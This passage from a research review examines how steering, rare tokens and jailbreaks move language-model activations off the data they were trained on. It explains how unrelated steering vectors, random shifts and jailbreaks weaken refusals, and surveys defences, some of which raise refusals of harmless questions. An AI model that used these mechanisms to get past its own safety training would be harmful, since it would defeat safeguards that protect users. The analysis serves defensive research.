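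A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third class, C, and a value that represents the context. With the patched activation, the network outputs A when this value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With natural activations, it outputs C only above a threshold of at least 1.25. Testing the patch only at low values would reveal nothing unusual, and no experiment can cover every context.

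These networks are hand-built, so they show that such errors are possible but not how often they occur in language models. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling harmful from harmless divergence.

### Training the intervention to stay close

One proposed way to keep patched activations close to natural ones is to adjust the intervention and leave the model unchanged. If a patch is meant to give one variable the value *u* and another the value *w*, the researchers average natural activations that already have both values. They then penalise the distance between the patched activation and this average while fitting the patching method. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the patches less accurate.

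They also tested a version of the penalty on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. Fitting the patches with this penalty alone, instead of by their effect on the answer, reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The patches fitted with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of the fitting, and the divergence measured during fitting explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

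The method requires researchers to know which variables matter and to find natural examples of each combination. For the language model, Grant and colleagues had to generate extra text because the original dataset contained few suitable examples. The penalty also reduces all divergence, whether harmful or harmless. Even a small remaining deviation can activate a hidden pathway.

### Returning steered activations to the data

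Stronger steering makes the intended concept more prominent but eventually makes the text incoherent. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. In GPT-2, rotating an activation by about 40 degrees in a random direction was enough to move it off its activation plateau.

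Luo and colleagues tried to repair steered activations with a diffusion model. They trained it to remove noise from one billion residual-stream activations, taken from the middle layer of a Llama model as it read web pages. The diffusion model makes no assumption that concepts are straight directions or that the data are flat. To repair a steered activation *a*, they first rescale each coordinate by its usual mean and spread, then mix the result with random noise ε:

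z = (1 − t)·a + t·ε

With *t* = 0.5, the mixture is half activation and half noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps and replaces the lost detail with detail typical of real activations. The noise erases many of the unnatural details but not a strong concept. A larger *t* corrects more but also erases more of the intended meaning.

The correction is only as good as the learned distribution. Luo and colleagues compared generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which depends on their means and covariances. For Llama 8B the distance was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions and 2.60 between two samples of real activations. This is an incomplete test, because later layers respond differently to real activations and to artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. A more direct test replaced real activations with versions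 that had gone through the noising and denoising. This raised the language model's loss by 0.05, while the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions raised it by 0.20. (The diffusion model had over three times as many parameters as the autoencoder.)

Luo and colleagues had a language model rate each steered text for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the intended concept. They tested three character traits and 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder. Denoising gave more fluent text at the same concept strength. For one trait, plain steering with a multiplier of 2 and denoised steering with a multiplier of 3 received the same fluency score. In another example, plain steering produced repetitive text about "the determination of the method", while denoised steering produced a sentence.

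These results are some of the best evidence that steering reduces fluency by moving activations away from real ones. Stronger steering increases both the strength of the concept and the distance from real activations, so either could cause a drop in fluency. This comparison holds the concept's strength roughly constant while denoising brings the activations closer to real ones. Denoising helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. In a smaller Llama model, the benefit also grew as the diffusion model trained with more compute and learned the distribution better.

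However, the denoising step changes many things at once. It may help by shortening activations that have become too long, or by removing a few especially disruptive directions. Repeating the experiment with a denoiser trained on artificial activations that match only the mean and covariance of real ones would show whether the finer shape of the data matters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model that capability declines with distance from the activation manifold, so it provides no independent evidence of this decline.

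Luo and colleagues' model treats each token separately and has no input specifying which concept the user wants. *UniSteer* (2026) addresses the second limitation with a generative model of activations that takes an instruction in ordinary language, so one model can steer towards many behaviours and combinations of them.

### Straight and curved paths

If real activations lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them passes through points where there are no real activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight paths with paths that follow the curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations in a late layer for each correct answer. The averages for the seven days form a loop in the order of the week.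 The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them and moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or straight across.

Along the curve, the model's most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any of the days. Geometry helps explain this. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, where no day is much closer than any other.

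They also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's answers, measured along a curve fitted to the answer probabilities. The table gives the correlations for four tasks, computed from unaltered activations.

| Task | Activation distance along the curve | Activation distance in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
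| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The steering comparison partly favours the curve by design. The curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday, so the model unsurprisingly answers "Tuesday" there, and someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday may not care about the answers in between. The reverse experiment is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the answers change in their natural order, and the path they found bent like the curve of real activations. This result was not guaranteed, because many different activations could produce the same answers.

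In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that steering activations in a straight line changed the spread of a model's predictions when they meant to change only the mean. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. As the mean of the numbers varied from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the activations traced a curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve changed the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

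Both studies use concepts with a natural order, such as dates and numbers, which makes it easy to fit a curve. Traits like honesty or politeness have no obvious sequence of intermediate values. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested curved steering on behaviours in two small language models and found that it worked best where the activations curved most. This would be expected if straight steering fails because it moves activations away from the data, since the two methods would follow the same path on a flat manifold.

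### Steered activations and the activations of prompts

Researchers who use steering to judge what a model might do in ordinary use need to know whether a prompt could also produce the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can. Their theorem covers random vectors and vectors computed as differences between average activations. It also covers a vector chosen to reproduce another prompt's activation at one token. In that case, the two runs almost surely differ at the next token, so no prompt reproduces the whole steered run.

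The result is weaker than it sounds because it rules out only exact matches between steered activations and real ones. Adding √2 to a fraction never gives another fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to the sum. The theorem applies even to a steering vector a billionth as long as the activation, which would make no noticeable difference to the model. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the question of how close steered activations come to real ones.

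They did measure some distances in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their procedure tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation is closest to the target, and moves on to the next position. With natural activations, the distance fell to about zero at the right token, and the procedure recovered every prompt exactly. With steered activations, it found no match even at the first token, and the nearest candidate was still far away. The nearest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, even under strong steering. Running the model on that text without steering gave its normal behaviour.

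Mishra and colleagues conclude that no other prompt can imitate the shift. But the original prompt would often stay closest for purely geometric reasons. Let *r* be the original activation, *v* the steering vector and r′ the activation of some other token. If *v* is perpendicular to the line from *r* to r′, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖r + v − r′‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖r − r′‖²

This is always larger than ‖v‖², the squared distance back to the original. Directions in a space with a thousand or more dimensions are often nearly perpendicular, so the result mainly shows that *v* does not point towards any of the other tokens. The search also covered only prompts of the same length as the original. In a separate test, the researchers tried longer prompts, some of which made the model behave much as it does under steering. These prompts' activations were even farther from the steered ones than the original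 prompt's were.

Similar behaviour does not require matching activations. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found that text could reproduce the effect of steering a model towards German almost perfectly, but matched another behaviour less closely. Mishra and colleagues rightly warn that someone who can only write prompts may be unable to produce a behaviour that steering induces. But the theorem doesn't show whether this is true of any particular behaviour, because two different activations can lie on the same side of a decision boundary.

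### Steering that weakens refusals

Steering a model with a vector unrelated to harmful requests sometimes makes it more likely to answer them. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector and the prompts, the share of harmful requests that a model answered rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50.

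Steering may weaken refusals by moving activations to places where safety training provided no examples. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found that steering two Qwen models in one direction weakened refusals, while steering in the opposite direction mostly strengthened refusals. Distance alone does not explain this difference, because a vector and its opposite move an activation equally far. In a Llama model, both directions weakened refusals, so distance may still play some part.

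Li and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the effect comes from steering vectors overlapping with a refusal direction found in earlier research. This direction is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Moving activations along it makes the model refuse more, and moving them the opposite way makes it refuse less. Li and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each steering vector and the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected refusals, which weakened when a vector pointed partly against the refusal direction and strengthened when it pointed partly along it. In the smallest model, the cosine explained almost none of the variation. The overlap also appeared to affect harmless requests, which a Qwen model refused more often when a vector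 pointed along the refusal direction.

Subtracting the refusal-direction component from a steering vector reduced the side effect by only about 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model, whereas it should have removed the effect if that direction were the whole cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusals depend on several directions, or that later layers recreate the component after its removal. The correlation may also be partly indirect, if vectors that overlap with the refusal direction also overlap with another direction that causes more of the harm.

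Li and Kasneci tested this last possibility by learning a direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests without weakening the intended effect of steering or causing more refusals of harmless requests. Removing this single direction brought safety back to about its normal level or better and largely preserved the intended effect. Removing the standard refusal direction helped much less. The steering vector still changed the model's behaviour as intended, so it must still have moved the activations substantially. Distance alone is therefore an unlikely cause of the harm.

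The experiment doesn't prove that the learned direction caused the original problem. Removing a component from a vector has the same effect as adding a push in the opposite direction, and the search favoured pushes that made the model refuse. In many cases, the model refused harmful requests more often with the corrected vector than with no steering. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a new push towards refusal that compensates for a different fault.

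*Steering Externalities* (2026) gives another reason to consider explanations other than missing data. In its experiments, vectors learned from harmless examples moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. The model has plenty of training data for harmless prompts and is right to answer them. The error arises because steering moves the activation of a request that is still harmful across an existing boundary into this familiar region, or at least closer to it.

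Direction also matters for behaviours unrelated to safety. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied how sharply a behaviour responds to small changes in the steering vector. They calculated a matrix of second derivatives and identified the sharp directions, those of greatest curvature, as its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Steering along these directions reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. Removing them from ordinary steering vectors improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested.

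This result could fit either explanation, but comparing the variance of real activations along sharp and flat directions would help to decide between them. If real activations hardly vary along the sharp directions, even a short step along one would leave the region the data covers, and the model would behave erratically, as the geometric claim predicts. If they vary widely along those directions, the model must be sensitive there for some other reason.

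## Observations of language models on inputs that training did not cover

For people who use a language model only through text, the geometric claim matters only if real inputs can move activations into poorly constrained regions. Tokens that almost never appeared in the training text might do this, and so might jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

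### Tokens that training rarely included

Developers usually fix the vocabulary of a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before training the model, and often build it from a different collection of text. Most tokenizers build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent neighbouring pieces, so a string that one document repeats many times can become its own token. A token is under-trained if it appears rarely or never in the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several tokens of the coding model StarCoder2 to single documents, including a list of solutions to a word game. Variable names and their parts account for 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026).

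A language model's embedding table has one row per token. Looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to multiplying the table by a vector that has a 1 at the token's position and zeros elsewhere. If a token never occurs in training, its entry in this vector is zero in every example, as a₃ was in the three-neuron layer, so the loss does not depend on the token's row. The row keeps its small random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them towards zero.

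A second table turns the final activation *h* into a score for each possible next token. If token *v* is not the correct one, a step of gradient descent changes its row in this table by

Δuᵥ = −η pᵥ h

where pᵥ is the probability that the model gave the token. A token that is never correct receives only steps of this kind. They make the model less likely to produce it but carry no information about its meaning. All unused tokens receive similar steps, so their rows end up pointing in similar directions. Some models use one table for both purposes, and then these steps also change the input embedding without making it more useful.

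Land and Bartolo used these effects to find under-trained tokens. In models with separate input and output embedding tables, they looked for short input embeddings. In models with one shared table, they looked for rows pointing in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. They then took the 2% of the vocabulary ranked most likely to be under-trained and tested it with prompts that make a normal token easy to repeat. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. In OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, the rankings closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. Testing the top 2% of that model's vocabulary confirmed 175 tokens, compared with 191 when they tested all of it.

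The prompt test is necessary because an embedding's length has several causes, as a reader points out in a comment on *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*. However, Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, recovered a known problem token of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from the weights in its output table, without running the model.

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Their number depended heavily on how well the tokenizer's training data matched the model's. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo 7B uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it had 178. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison is good evidence that missing data cause the failures.

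When Land and Bartolo gave such tokens to OpenAI models older than GPT-4o, the models often replaced them with invented text and then failed to distinguish the input from their own wrong answer. The output sometimes became repetitive. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study, GlitchProber, in which these tokens substantially changed attention patterns and middle-layer activations. The later layers evidently do not correct a bad embedding the way they correct a small random perturbation.

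### The same text in different tokens

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates from a wider test. It checked every token in ten models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Google's Gemma 4, by having each model repeat the token exactly, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed at least one test. In Llama 3.1 8B, 9% of tokens failed the repetition test, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed failures for only 0.4% of the equally large vocabulary of Llama 3 8B. Land and Bartolo used a much stricter standard for failure, so most of the additional failures probably involve tokens that training did include but that the model learned imperfectly.

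Tang and colleagues then replaced each failing token with other tokens that spell the same text. One model had described a fort-building game when someone mentioned "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. After the replacement, it gave a relevant answer. On average, 85% of the failing tokens passed all three tests after replacement. The text and the model's weights were unchanged, so the model could handle these strings when they entered activation space through better-trained embeddings.

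Splitting a token also makes its letters easier for the model to identify, which should help with spelling and counting even if the original embedding was well trained. But the repair rate was still 82% among tokens that had failed the repetition test. The repair rate depended heavily on the choice of replacement. Tang and colleagues searched for the best replacement sequence for each token, using different prompts from those in the final test. A fixed rule that split each token into its two parts repaired only 38% to 44% of failures in the three models where they tried it.

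Some strange answers are not caused by bad embeddings. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as a recent case of a glitch token, but that post describes a prompt that refers to text below it when there is none. The post suggests that Claude Opus 5 was filling in what seemed to be missing.

### A region of refused requests

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied why jailbreaks work by examining the activations of Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model from 2023. They recorded the last token's activation for 32,507 prompts, including harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbreaks from seven methods. In two-dimensional plots, the refused requests formed a cluster, and most jailbreaks lay outside it. The jailbreaks' shift away from the cluster was largest in the early and middle layers. Gao and colleagues call the edge of the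 cluster the safety boundary and propose that jailbreaks succeed by moving harmful requests across it.

The plots are weak evidence for the shape of this boundary. Gao and colleagues made them with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a page so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The match cannot be very close, because up to 4,097 points can all be equally far apart in 4,096 dimensions, but only three can on a page. Groups that overlap on the page may still be easy to separate with a flat boundary in the full space, so the plots do not support the conclusion that no flat boundary separates harmful from harmless requests. Whether the groups look separable also depends on sample size. In a similar plot with 100 prompts of each type, a straight line seemed to separate harmful from harmless requests, but with 5,000 of each it did not.

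In another experiment, which did not depend on plots, Gao and colleagues moved the activations of harmful requests a distance *r* in a random direction. Without a shift, the model resisted over 99% of the requests. This share fell as *r* grew, most steeply between 10 and 20 in the first layer and at larger distances in deeper layers. Random movement can therefore weaken refusals, as some unrelated steering vectors do.

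The steep drop looks like the edge of an activation plateau and may not be specific to safety. A shift large enough to disrupt refusals may disrupt every other behaviour as well. Applying the same shifts to harmless requests and checking when the answers break down would help to show whether the drop is specific to refusals. The larger distances in deeper layers are also hard to interpret. The norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a shift of 20 may be a smaller relative change in a late layer than in an early one.

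### Holding activations inside the boundary

Gao and colleagues built a defence that pulls extreme values back towards the mean. In selected layers, it replaces the value *x* of a coordinate with

x′ = μ + α tanh( β(x − μ) )

where μ is the mean of the layer's activation values for harmful requests. The new value can never be more than α away from μ. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, a value 0.5 above the mean moves to 0.49 above it, but a value 4 above moves to 1.93 above. An automatic search chose the settings and the layers: 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B, 2 and 12 in Llama 2 7B, 5 and 14 in a small Qwen model, and 2, 11 and 14 in Vicuna-13B.

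The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that two of the models resisted under four kinds of attack. Method A belongs to the same family as the attack that Gao and colleagues used to tune the defence.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, undefended | Vicuna-7B, defended | Llama 2 7B, undefended | Llama 2 7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Method B | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
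| Method C | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| Method D | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

The defence hardly slowed Vicuna-7B or changed the quality of its ordinary answers. But it worked perfectly only against the family of attacks it was tuned on, and its average success rate on this model was about 70%, compared with the "over 98%" in the paper's abstract. Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to Vicuna's limited safety training, which may have left the model without a clear boundary to return to.

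The results also cast doubt on the measured region. Before the defence, less than 40% of jailbreak activations lay inside the region of harmful requests. The defence moved all of them inside, but many attacks still succeeded. One likely reason is that the defence limits each coordinate separately, which confines activations to a box. Most of a box in thousands of dimensions is far from any real activation, so a point inside it may not resemble a request that the model would refuse.

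### A direction that jailbreaks share

If jailbreaks worked by reaching arbitrary empty space, different types should move activations in unrelated directions. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven models. For each type that worked, they averaged the activations for requests with the jailbreak and subtracted the average for the same requests without it, using activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction.

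In the four models most vulnerable to jailbreaks, all the resulting vectors pointed partly the same way. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model, far above the roughly 1/64 typical of random directions. If the vectors are equally long and each is the sum of one shared part and a separate part perpendicular to all the other parts, the shared part would account for half to two thirds of the squared length. Vectors from an unsuccessful jailbreak and from an unrelated emotion were much less similar to the rest, so a general tendency of activations to cluster in one direction does not fully explain the overlap.

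Ball and colleagues also subtracted each vector while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. The model then refused many of these requests, even when the two types shared little wording. Subtracting a random vector of the same length was much less effective. The result held in the more strongly safety-trained Llama models for the few jailbreaks that worked on them.

This transfer suggests a common mechanism but does not prove one. Subtracting a vector that points away from refusal pushes the model towards refusal, which could stop a jailbreak whatever made it work. The harmfulness direction, the average difference between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them, explains only part of the similarity between the jailbreak vectors. The vectors pointed against this direction in three of the four models, but removing it made them only slightly less similar. Ball and colleagues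 also found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak reduced the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeded.

Their results are more consistent with a meaningful shift in activations across one boundary than with a jump into an arbitrary region without training data. But they do not explain why the boundary is in the wrong place for these prompts. Safety training may have included too few requests with unusual wording to position the boundary correctly for them, even if every successful jailbreak crosses it in a similar direction.

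### Probes trained on one kind of harm

A probe makes the effect of narrow data easier to see, because researchers choose all of its training examples. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions for household robots. Some are openly harmful, such as "ignite the curtain". Others use harmless words but describe a physical hazard, such as putting a metal fork in the microwave. Their main dataset has 300 safe instructions, 113 openly harmful ones and 187 physical hazards.

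They trained linear probes on the activations of four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using one layer per model. The ranges in the table cover all four models.

| Harm in the probe's training data | Openly harmful instructions detected | Physical hazards detected | Safe instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 87–91% | 20–33% | 0% |
| Physical hazards | 68–85% | 77–81% | 0% |
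| Both | 94–97% | 79–82% | 12–14% |

A probe trained only on openly harmful instructions missed most physical hazards, and results were similar for two other model families. This follows from the probe-counting argument if physical hazards move activations along directions in which the openly harmful examples did not constrain the probe.

Adding physical hazards to the training data raised detection to about 80%, so the activations contained the information needed for detection. When Wang and colleagues asked the same models in words whether each instruction was safe, the models flagged 85% to 96% of the hazards, but also 25% to 39% of the safe instructions.

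Part of the gap in the table may come from the probes' thresholds. The narrow probes flagged no safe instructions, so their thresholds for flagging harm were stricter than the combined probe's. Comparing the probes at the same false-alarm rate would measure more fairly how badly the boundary was placed. The division between the two kinds of harm is also rough, because Wang and colleagues made it with a list of 25 keywords.

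Wording helps even the combined probe. A classifier that uses only the words of an instruction detected 70% of the physical hazards. To remove this shortcut, Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 instructions in which danger depends on the combination of an object and a place, so neither alone is a reliable clue. On combinations absent from its training data, a new probe scored a random unsafe instruction higher than a random safe one 72% of the time, compared with 40% for a control probe trained on labels without physical meaning. The new probe had learned something about physical danger, but its boundary was much less reliable on these instructions.

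### Training on simulated activations

Like narrow probes, defences that learn from known jailbreaks work poorly on kinds of input missing from their training data. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaSteer, an existing method that steers suspicious activations towards refusal, on Mistral 7B. Another model scored Mistral's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. When AlphaSteer was trained on one of six families of jailbreaks, the average score on the other five was 32. When it was trained on three families, the average on the remaining three was still 30. That average fell to about 7 only when those three were added to the training data.

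Chen and colleagues therefore tried to cover the space without any jailbreak examples. They start from the activation *h* of a harmful request that the model refuses and add a vector of fixed length *R* in a learned direction *v*:

h′ = h + R·v

One method for finding useful directions searches for vectors that cause large, consistent changes in a later layer across many prompts, and penalizes directions that resemble one another. In Mistral 7B, an average of 267 of 512 such directions turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

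The defence is a small network *f* that assigns higher values to activations of refused requests than to others. At each step, it moves an activation in the direction that increases *f* fastest:

h ← h + η∇f(h)

Training makes this gradient small around harmless activations and large around simulated jailbreaks. It alternates between finding simulated activations where the gradient is still small and increasing the gradient there. Adversarial training of an image classifier similarly alternates between attacking the classifier and correcting it.

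Chen and colleagues checked whether the simulated activations resembled real jailbreaks by taking the first ten principal components of the real activations for each of six jailbreak families. They defined coverage as the share of a simulated activation's squared length that lies within those ten dimensions, averaged over the 20 simulated activations with the highest share. In Llama 3 8B, coverage rose for all six families during training while the harmfulness scores fell. Without the adversarial step, coverage stayed low and the defence improved less.

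Coverage is a loose measure of resemblance. An activation and its exact opposite have the same coverage, so a simulated point with high coverage may not lie near a real one. Choosing the best 20 also hides how many simulated activations are far from any real jailbreak. Chen and colleagues treat coverage as an aid to interpretation, not proof of the cause.

The harmfulness scores are stronger evidence for the method. The table gives averages over the six families, none of which the defence was trained on, and the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions that each model refused.

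| Model | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, defended | Harmless questions refused, undefended | Harmless questions refused, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 4.0 | 7.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 5.3 | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 4.5 | 4.6% | 23.3% |

The averages are about as low as those of AlphaSteer, which did learn from real jailbreaks. This supports the view that training data was missing from particular regions and that artificial points can partly fill them. However, the models also refuse many more harmless questions, so the new boundary puts some of these on the wrong side. This problem was somewhat worse with AlphaSteer.

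"Unseen" here means absent from the defence's training data. All six attack families were already public, and published attacks over-represent methods that worked on earlier, undefended models. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested a version of one family that adapted to the defended Mistral model. The attack's score rose from 7.1 to 12.6, and to 15.5 when it had access to the defence's gradient. The score for the undefended model was 63.3.
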